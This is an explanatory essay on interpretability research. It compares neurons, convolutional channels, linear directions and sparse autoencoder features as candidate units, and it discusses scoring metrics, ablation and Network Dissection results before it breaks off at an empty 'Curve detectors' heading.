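# What Counts as a Unit in Neural Network Interpretability: Neurons, Channels, Directions and Sparse Autoencoder Features

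## The parts of a network that might carry meaning

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of constants in the calculation, until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the steps by hand, the trained network comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by working out what each quantity inside the network stands for and what it does.

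Interpretability researchers must first decide which quantities to look at. The AI company Anthropic (2025) describes its method as two steps, first finding building blocks that a person can interpret and then describing the circuits, the small connected sets in which those blocks interact to produce the output. The second step depends on the first. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calls an analysis doomed if it starts from the wrong parts. For example, if a network stores its information in combinations of neurons, a researcher who examines neurons one at a time will not learn much. Even methods thought to make very few assumptions rely on one about which components deserve study.

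Early studies treated the neuron as the basic unit. Researchers then found neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns, and many of them switched to learned combinations of neurons, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few of today's tools work with neurons. They think this is a mistake, as do Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, all writing from the interpretability company Goodfire.

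### Ways to read a layer

A network computes in stages, or layers. At each stage it holds a list of numbers, and it computes each list from earlier ones. The value that an entry takes on a particular input is its activation: a photograph of a dog produces one set of activations in a layer, a photograph of a car another. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the parts that researchers use in causal explanations, write the list as a vector $\mathbf{a}$ with entries $a_1, a_2, \ldots$

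The most obvious unit to examine is a single entry in a layer's list of numbers. In a typical layer, each entry starts as a weighted sum of earlier numbers and then passes through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one such value, taken after the nonlinear step. Tigges and colleagues use the word this way for language models. Mueller and colleagues use it more loosely for any single coordinate of a layer's output, and concede that this hides differences between neurons in different places.

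Networks for images often have channels. A convolutional network slides a small filter, which is a pattern of weights, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches. The filter and its grid of values together form a channel. A researcher either reads the grid position by position or condenses it into one value for the whole picture.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Each block of the network takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the additions so far.

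The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Attention heads are in a different block and move information between tokens. To work out whom "she" refers to, for example, a model needs heads to carry information from the name to the pronoun. A neuron's activation is one number per token, whereas a head outputs a vector.

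Nothing forces anyone to read a layer one entry at a time. A direction is a weighted combination of the entries, read as one number:

$$d = \alpha \cdot a_i + \beta \cdot a_j + \ldots + b$$

Mueller and colleagues stress that the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not part of the network's own computation. Researchers have to find them, often by training a small classifier to detect some property from the layer's activations. A neuron is the special case of a direction with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest. Researchers can test every neuron in a network, but they can't test every direction because there are infinitely many.

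A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an automatic way to get a manageable set of directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes down to two steps:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(E x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = D f + b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's list of values, $f$ holds the activations of the dictionary's entries, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$. Training sets the constants $c$ and $b$ along with the two matrices. The matrix $E$ takes a great many weighted combinations of $x$, far more than $x$ has entries. The ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and a penalty during training keeps the number of survivors small. Then $D$ adds the survivors back up. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of an image network, puts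 the same thing as a sum:

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

An SAE feature is one entry in the dictionary. It has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$ that changes with the input.

Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things called features: neurons, linear directions, SAE dictionary entries and the components of circuits. Their own definition covers any subspace of a layer's representation, meaningful or not. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for the fundamental units of a network's representation, leaving open what those units are.

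### What makes a part a unit

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a more workable definition of a unit: "a smaller part of a neural network that can have an independent meaning". Its framework, NeuronEval, scores short text descriptions of what such parts respond to. The simplest units are single neurons and single channels, but the definition also includes linear combinations of neurons, SAE features and any other scalar (single-number) function of the network's inputs. It excludes attention heads and other larger components that have no single-number activation.

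The word "part" doesn't fit well here, since it has to cover a direction whose weights come from someone's classifier. But the phrase "independent meaning" causes most of the difficulty, because it can refer to at least three different requirements.

One criterion is that the unit be legible, meaning that a person can say what it responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues set out to evaluate this. For them, a good description approximates the function from the input to the unit's activation, so it must distinguish the inputs that activate the unit strongly from those that do not. Bereska and Gavves doubt that human understanding should be the test. A change too small for people to see can make a network misclassify an image, and on one interpretation this happens because the network relies on informative patterns that are alien to us. Requiring legibility would leave such patterns out of the explanation.

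"Independent" also suggests that a unit should be self-contained, so that we can understand it without looking at the others. Bereska and Gavves ask for something close to this when they say that a feature, by definition, cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Neurons may well not meet this standard. Mueller and colleagues point out that the computations of individual neurons are not entirely independent, and that a set of neurons sometimes encodes a concept jointly. For instance, researchers have traced gender bias in language models to localised groups of neurons, and in such a case the unit is perhaps the whole group rather than any single neuron.

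Another question is whether the network uses the quantity. Many quantities computed from a layer track something in the input but make no difference to the output. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. Suppose a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer causes it, because some other concept, encoded earlier, might drive both the activations and the refusal. To test for causation, researchers have to change the quantity and see whether the output changes.

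The crudest such change is ablation, which means setting a unit to zero or to its average value. Mueller and colleagues write the result of an intervention as an indirect effect:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The unit $z$ has the natural value $z_1$ on the input $x$. The researcher sets it to $z_2$ instead and measures $m$, a property of the output such as the probability of a refusal. A large difference in $m$ is good evidence that the output depends on the unit. A small difference is weaker evidence that it does not, at least for attention heads, since other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

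A unit can be interpretable even if the network doesn't use it. Oikarinen and colleagues mention directions that represent a concept but have no direct effect on the output. They treat how a unit's activation affects the output as a separate, equally important problem, which they don't address. There may also be units that the network relies on heavily but that nobody can describe.

Much of the disagreement over units is about which of these demands a unit must meet. Oikarinen and colleagues measure legibility, while Bereska and Gavves would give up legibility and keep irreducibility. The researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 emphasize use. Tigges and colleagues study a neuron's computational role first and the similarity of the texts that activate it second. Shone and Dunlap examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),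 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through neurons, which also involves examining each neuron's effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, class SAEs as correlational, so it takes a further experiment to show that the network uses what an SAE has found.

Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a neuron and still disagree about whether it is a unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, SAE features, directions and circuits as compatible descriptions of the same computation at different scales and in different forms. On this view, researchers don't have to choose one of them as the unit.

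### A dog, a car and two numbers

Take a layer with only two values. Suppose it reads (4, 3) on a picture of a dog and (3, −4) on a picture of a car. (A neuron with a ReLU could never read −4, but many current language models have gated neurons, whose value is the product of two quantities, and those can go negative.) Here are some numbers one might compute from it:

| Quantity | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
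| First neuron | 4 | 3 |
| Second neuron | 3 | −4 |
| Direction (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 0 |
| SAE-style feature: ReLU(direction reading − 1) | 4 | 0 |

The first neuron responds almost equally to both pictures. The direction's reading is 0.8 times the first value plus 0.6 times the second, which gives 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 for the dog and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for the car. The SAE-style feature subtracts 1 from this reading and applies the ReLU, so the dog's 5 becomes 4, and the car's 0 becomes −1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

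The subtraction helps with a third picture, say a sofa with activations (1, −0.5), though it has no obvious benefit for the first two. The direction gives 0.5 for the sofa, which wrongly suggests a slight presence of dog, while the feature gives 0. However, the subtraction also makes it less accurate to rebuild the dog's activations from the feature. Multiplying the feature's 4 by (0.8, 0.6) gives (3.2, 2.4) instead of (4, 3).

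The neuron, the direction and the SAE-style feature are all single numbers computed from the same layer, so all three are units in the sense of Oikarinen and colleagues. In these pictures, the direction and the feature are easier to interpret, since "dog" describes either of them, while describing the first neuron takes "dog or car". The first neuron is also less self-contained, because checking the sign of the second helps a great deal in telling whether the first neuron's activation came from a dog or a car.

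The table doesn't show how the network uses these values. The next layer might use only the first value, because what matters there is whether the picture shows something that can move. In that case the network uses the first neuron, and only the researcher computes the dog direction. Or the next layer might weight the two values by 0.8 and 0.6, in which case the network does use the direction. The activations are identical in both cases. Ablation also needs care, because removing the dog direction from the dog's activations changes (4, 3) to (0, 0), which sets the first neuron to zero as well.

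A neuron like the first one is polysemantic, which means that it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Somebody who thinks in terms of "things that move" might see nothing odd about this neuron.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. It is easily confused with polysemanticity, and the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the difference. The toy layer shows polysemanticity without superposition. The car's direction, (0.6, −0.8), gives 0 for the dog and 5 for the car, and it is at right angles to the dog's direction. The two concepts therefore fit into two dimensions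 without overlap. The first neuron is polysemantic only because these directions are at an angle to the layer's native axes, the coordinates in which the computer stores its values. Superposition would begin if a third concept, such as a bird, had to share the same two numbers.

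## The view that any single-number function of the input can be a unit

Oikarinen and colleagues give the most permissive answer, counting any single-number function of the input as a unit. Under their definition, even seventeen times the activation of the toy layer's second neuron minus that of its first is a unit, though nobody has any reason to care about it.

Oikarinen and colleagues count any single-number function of the input as a unit for a practical reason, not as a theory of what networks are made of. Researchers write short text descriptions of units, such as "dog" or "legal language", but each group grades its descriptions in its own way, usually without saying why. The loose definition let Oikarinen and colleagues put the grading methods of 19 earlier studies into one form, NeuronEval, and check which of them work.

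### From a unit to a score

Take a unit $k$ and a collection of $n$ inputs, say photographs. Run each photograph through the network as far as the unit's layer and write down the activation. (For a channel, write down a summary of its grid, such as the average.) The unit is now a list of $n$ numbers:

$$[a_k]_i = f_k(x_i)$$

Next take a description $t$, such as "dog", and go through the same photographs recording how well it fits each one:

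$$[c_t]_i = P(t \mid x_i)$$

An entry might be the fraction of human raters who see a dog in the picture, a label that came with the dataset, or another model's prediction. These entries make the description a list of $n$ numbers too, and its score is some measure of how well the two lists agree.

The best thing about the permissive view is that it allows different kinds of units to be compared with the same test. A neuron, a direction and an SAE feature each give a list of length $n$, and a formula for comparing lists can't depend on where they came from. A researcher who wants to know whether neurons or SAE features are easier to describe can therefore use the same photographs, labels and formula for both, whereas the advocates of each would otherwise choose their own test.

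Many of the formulas need yes-or-no values. One way to get them, written $B$ below, is to turn the highest activations (the top 5%, for instance) into 1 and the rest into 0, and to round the labels. Then $B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)$ counts the inputs on which the unit is active and the description also fits, while $\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1$ counts all the inputs on which the unit is active. Three common scores are:

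$$\text{Recall} = \frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(c_t) \rVert_1}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1 + \lVert B(c_t) \rVert_1 - B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. Recall is therefore the share of the unit's active inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the unit is active. The two names are swapped if the neuron is instead treated as a detector, for example of dogs, and some earlier studies use them that way. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

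### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the pets, so $B(a_k) = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The labels for "dog" are $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$. Both vectors are 1 in two places, which gives a recall of 2/3, a precision of 2/2 and an IoU of 2/3. The labels for "animal" are all ones, which gives a recall of 3/3, a precision of 3/6 and an IoU of 3/6.

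| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the right answer and has a perfect score in every column, but only IoU ranks it above all the other labels. "Animal", which is too general, has the same recall, and "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, have the same precision.

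This matters because researchers rely on recall. Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures recall, so the description "animal" would have passed.

A description that fits only the top inputs can also miss most of what a channel does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated the channels of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each picture. The 0.2% of pictures that activated a channel most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%.

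### Two sanity checks

The pets example suggests two general tests of the scores. The missing labels test deletes half of a unit's correct labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test starts with the correct labels and adds false ones at random until there are twice as many labels as before, which imitates a description that is too general. The score should fall in both tests.

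Oikarinen and colleagues scaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units on both tests, which is not a demanding standard.

They tried 18 metrics in eight settings:

- final-layer neurons in two image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class;
- hidden neurons in two image classifiers;
- the concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model, a network whose makers train one layer to report named properties (here, of birds);
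- linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the same bird properties from another model's activations;
- final-layer neurons in two sizes of the language model GPT-2, each of which stands for a possible next token.

They also simulated ideal units whose activity matches a concept perfectly.

Five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, so only four of the five are effectively distinct. Recall failed because adding false labels didn't lower it for any unit. Precision failed because removing labels lowered it for fewer than half of the units.

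The passes are based on averages, and some metrics that passed did poorly in particular settings. For the final layer of a classifier of places, deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons. Correlation and cosine similarity both stayed above 97% in every setting on both tests. However, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations can ruin cosine similarity, even though the constant makes no difference to the network because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation looks like the safest choice because it avoids this problem by subtracting the average first, and it was also the best metric at picking the right description for units whose meaning was already known.

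The hidden neurons are a weaker test than the others because nobody knows their correct descriptions. For each neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the available label with the highest IoU as correct. This favors IoU, although correlation did at least as well on the same neurons.

### Why rarely active units are a problem

Why do so many respectable metrics fail? Mostly because units are silent most of the time.

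Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and its description fits exactly those 10. If the description also fitted 10 inputs on which the unit is inactive, half of its matches would be wrong. IoU would fall from 1 to 10/20, or 0.5, but accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and description agree, would fall only from 1 to 9,990/10,000, or 0.999. The drop in accuracy is small because accuracy also counts the 9,980 inputs on which the unit is inactive and the description doesn't apply.

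If an ideal unit is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, the extra labels test lowers accuracy by $\gamma$ and the missing labels test lowers it by $\gamma/2$. Both drops approach zero as the unit becomes rarer, whereas IoU falls by half whatever $\gamma$ is. On the extra labels test, the drops in AUC (the area under the ROC curve) and balanced accuracy also approach zero. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, and people use it specifically to deal with rare cases.

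SAE features are the most obviously affected, since SAE training pushes them to be active as rarely as possible. Two well-known SAE studies from Anthropic scored descriptions by rank correlation on a set of inputs that was half top-activating and half random. This scoring method failed the extra labels test.

None of Oikarinen and colleagues' eight settings includes an SAE feature, and their language-model units all come from the final layer. To cover SAE features, they rely on a simulation, which includes units active on only one input in 10,000, and on the argument that the arithmetic is the same for every kind of unit. The argument seems right, because the formulas use only the two lists. It supports a warning about how to score SAE features, but it isn't evidence of how well they would do.

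The permissive view makes it possible to compare different kinds of unit on the same scale, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of image models and looked for the features that best matched human labels for bird photographs and everyday scenes, scoring the matches with F1. Trained SAEs did clearly better than untrained ones but much worse than linear probes. The comparison favors the probes, because they learned from the human labels and the SAEs never saw them.

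An untrained SAE matches the labels better as its dictionary grows, because more candidates produce more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score. A feature can also match the label for spotted breasts by tracking something that tends to accompany them in a photo collection. To test for this, they used an image editor to change one property at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features responded. For one type of SAE on the bird photographs, a bigger dictionary generally brought better matches but a much weaker response to the edits.

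Good metrics are also expensive. Correlation requires labels for every input, whereas recall requires them only for the top inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that human labels cost about $600 for one description of one unit. They cut this by a factor of roughly 150 by choosing the most informative pictures and accounting for raters' mistakes.

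### What a high score leaves open

A direction with randomly chosen weights is still a single-number function of the input, as is the earlier example of seventeen times one neuron's activation minus another's. Does the permissive view offer any reason to reject such directions as units?

Random directions do not always get low scores, because descriptions fit some of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a language model's activations while holding the encoder at its random starting values, so each feature was close to a random direction with a learned threshold. A language model described each feature, and a second one used the description to guess which texts activated the feature. The guesses were more than 70% accurate for roughly 30% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

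In another version, each dictionary direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Training can still change a direction a good deal within that limit, so this result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained transformers, so a description could be accurate even when the network had learned nothing. The features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

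The scores are partly responsible for the lack of a gap between trained and random. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't, which amounts to measuring balanced accuracy. Heap and colleagues used AUC. Both metrics fail the extra labels test. A stricter score might well separate trained from random, as F1 did for Klotz and colleagues.

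No choice of metric will fix the deeper problem that the list $a_k$ depends on the network only up to the unit's own layer. Deleting or replacing every later layer would leave each score unchanged. "Dog" is an equally good description of the toy layer's dog direction whether or not the next layer uses it. NeuronEval can rank descriptions of a unit and show that one set of units is easier to describe than another, but it can't show which units the network uses.

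Oikarinen and colleagues never say that it can. Still, the permissive view is a weak answer to the question of what the parts of a network are, because it gives a sensible rule for which candidates to test but no reason to keep any of them.

### Describing a unit by its effect

One could instead describe a unit by what it does to the output. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g\big(f_k(x),\, f_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

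where $f_{\neg k}(x)$ stands for everything else in the unit's layer and $g$ for all the later layers. An input-based description approximates the step from $x$ to $f_k(x)$, meaning what makes the unit active. An output-based description approximates the step from $z$ to $g(z, f_{\neg k}(x))$, meaning what happens to the output when a researcher sets the unit to $z$.

Oikarinen and colleagues restrict NeuronEval to input-based descriptions, the more common kind, and say that leaving out output-based descriptions is perhaps the framework's most significant limitation.

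Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a feature's description should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. In one of their examples, a feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model start to write about war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

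They compared descriptions written from the texts that activate a unit most with descriptions written from the words that the unit promotes. To find the promoted words, they either multiplied the unit's vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, or amplified the unit and recorded which words became more likely. They then tested every description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the unit and sentences that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first set activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge model read text written with the unit amplified and text written with each of two random units amplified, and had to pick which matched the description.

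Descriptions from activating texts usually scored higher than the others on the input test and lower on the output test. For the MLP neurons of one Llama model, they passed the input test 86% of the time, against 71% for descriptions from the matrix method. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests. The output test is noisy, and the judge would be right a third of the time by guessing, but the pattern held for both neurons and SAE features.

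Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions of SAE features by hand. They found the two similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

Output descriptions can also cover units that input descriptions miss. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection activates them, so their activations are all zero and can't be correlated with anything. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those tested in MLP layers.

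Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found an even sharper split between what activates an SAE feature and what amplifying it does. They gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the words that activate the feature match the words its vector promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted words. One feature, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school". Another has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to the right degree produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

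Few features had high values on both scores. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, while features in the middle layers scored low on both. The middle features may still affect the output, because the output score covers only words that a feature's own vector promotes and so misses features that work by changing what later layers compute. Discarding features with low output scores improved the results of steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a chosen topic, two- to threefold.

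A complete description of a unit probably has to cover both its inputs and its effects on the output. But looking at outputs doesn't rule out random directions as units, because pushing a layer's activations far enough along almost any direction will change the output somehow. In a test where researchers edit one fact about a city and try to leave the others alone, Korznikov and colleagues got a score of 0.73 from SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points, and 0.72 from ordinary ones. Amplifying a unit shows what the network would do if the unit were unusually active. To learn whether the network depends on the unit at its ordinary values, researchers have to remove it and compare the damage with that from removing other units.

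## The view that neurons and channels are the units

The network computes each neuron's value, applies a nonlinear function to it, and passes the result to later layers. It does none of this for a random combination of neurons, which exists only once a researcher has chosen the weights. This difference is a reason to prefer neurons to random combinations, a reason that the permissive view does not include.

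Neurons are also convenient. They come with the network, there are finitely many of them, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give this last point as an aim of their method, which interprets the network's own computation directly. An SAE rebuilds a layer only approximately, so an odd SAE feature might come from the SAE rather than the network. Neurons avoid this ambiguity because they are part of the network.

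### Why the nonlinear function matters

Suppose that two layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no nonlinear function between them. Take any rotation $Q$, and insert it between the layers along with the opposite rotation $Q^T$, which undoes it:

$$y = W_2\, Q^T Q\, W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

We can now treat $Q W_1$ as the weights of the first layer and $W_2 Q^T$ as the weights of the second. This changes the values between the layers but not the output for any input. In such a network, there is no more reason to treat the individual entries as units than to treat any rotated set as units.

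A ReLU between the layers breaks this equivalence. Say the middle layer holds (1, −1) before the ReLU. Without the rotation, the ReLU turns it into (1, 0). With a rotation by 45 degrees, (1, −1) first becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves alone because it has no negative entries, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again:

$$(1,-1) \xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}} (1, 0)$$

$$(1,-1) \xrightarrow{\text{rotate}} (1.41, 0) \xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}} (1.41, 0) \xrightarrow{\text{rotate back}} (1,-1)$$

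The two networks compute different things. In the unrotated one, the ReLU sets the second neuron's −1 to 0, and no later layer can recover it. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes determines what information survives. Reordering the neurons, or doubling one neuron's value and halving its outgoing weights, still leaves the output unchanged, but these changes only relabel or rescale the axes.

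This is a good argument that neurons are special to the computation, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a meaning. The directions for concepts can still lie at an angle to the neurons, as they did in the toy layer with the dog and the car, and a ReLU doesn't rule this out.

The argument also applies to only part of the network. The layer after a ReLU takes weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights can be adjusted to cancel any rotation of those inputs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rely on this in *Network Dissection* when they rotate a layer's output and adjust the rest of the network to compensate. A transformer's residual stream has no ReLU of its own, since the blocks only read from it and add to it. The argument therefore supports treating the neurons in the MLP blocks as units, but not single entries of the residual stream.

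### Why a whole channel counts as one unit

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, each with a 13 by 13 grid of values. Researchers normally count 256 units in this layer, one per channel, rather than counting each of the 43,264 values it produces for every picture as a separate unit.

Researchers treat a channel as one unit because all 169 of its values come from the same filter. The network applies that filter's weights at every position, so a filter that responds to dog faces in the top left corner also responds to them in the bottom right. Explaining each value separately would mean giving the same explanation 169 times.

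However, a channel is one unit only in how the network computes it. After AlexNet pools neighboring values, its next layer has a separate weight for each part of the grid, so it can treat a dog in one corner differently from a dog in another.

To compare a channel with a description such as "dog", researchers usually have to reduce the grid to something simpler. Network Dissection keeps the positions. For each channel $k$ it finds a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed, counting every position in every picture. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and marks the region $M_k(x)$ where the channel is above its threshold. The score compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that has the label $c$:

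$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the same overlap measure as before, except that it counts pixels instead of pictures. The alternatives are to average the grid or to take its largest value. Suppose that a channel has a threshold of 5 and produces these grids:

| Picture | Average | Maximum | Positions above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog: 10 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.06 | 10 | 1 |
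| Large dog: 10 at 40 positions, 0 elsewhere | 2.37 | 10 | 40 |
| Faint texture: 0.1 at every position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average discards where the channel responded and how concentrated the response was, so here the faint texture scores higher than the small dog. The maximum can be high for a dog of any size, but it doesn't distinguish one strong reading from forty, and a single outlier can determine it. Pixel-level scoring keeps the location and extent of the response but discards its strength, so a 6 and a 60 count the same. It also discards everything below the threshold, which is a serious loss if, as Oikarinen and Weng found, most of a channel's effect comes from outside its highest activations.

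### Matching channels to concepts

For Network Dissection, Bau, Zhou and their coauthors combined several image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. They gave each channel the label with the highest IoU and called the channel a detector if that IoU was above 0.04.

Network Dissection also compared its labels with human judgment. For a version of AlexNet that classifies places, people had already written short descriptions of each channel after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Other raters confirmed the description for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, but for only 57 of the 96 in the first. Raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for those 194 channels, compared with 91% of the human descriptions.

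In a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break the confirmed channels down by type:

| Type of concept | First layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 21 |

About three quarters of the channels in the last convolutional layer had a description that people accepted, and the concepts became more complex with depth. But the raters saw only the patches that activated a channel most. This is the recall test again, and a description that is too broad can pass it, as "animal" does for a neuron that responds only to pets.

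The 2020 study applied the method to VGG-16, a larger network that classifies scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, which matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. One channel matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues used the channel's maximum activation to detect airplanes in a separate set of photographs and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

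That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only two of the 1,000 classes in the separate set are airplanes. If the test makes errors at the same rate on airplanes and on everything else, and the classes are equally large, it will raise more than 80 false alarms for every airplane it finds. The channel clearly responds more to airplanes than to most things, but "airplane" is far from a full description of what it responds to.

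*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes how channels are matched to concepts. It calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that nobody explained the choice. If a channel's region and a concept's region are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area to reach the threshold. Even so, only a small fraction of the channels in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, reach it for any concept.

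The criticism is fair, though the method's design also keeps the scores low. A channel is above its own threshold at only 0.5% of positions. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, a channel whose region lies entirely inside the concept still has an IoU of at most 0.1. Bau, Zhou and their coauthors found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of networks. The choice of threshold therefore matters less for comparisons, including their comparison of AlexNet's channels with rotated ones, in which the rotated layer matched far fewer concepts.

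According to the same critique, matching can't show whether the network uses a channel for the concept in its label. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues partly addressed this by setting channels to zero. In VGG-16, the four channels that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 channels and removed the other 492, the network still recognized ski resorts 77.7% of the time.

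The pattern held for the other scenes too. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important channels lowered accuracy to 53.0%, whereas removing the 492 least important lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on small sets of channels for particular scenes. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because Bau and colleagues chose the channels by how much damage removing them did, not by how well they matched a concept, though they also found that channels important to many scenes tended to match concepts better. They did not remove 20 directions chosen in the same way, so the experiment can't show that channels are better units than directions.

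### Curve detectors

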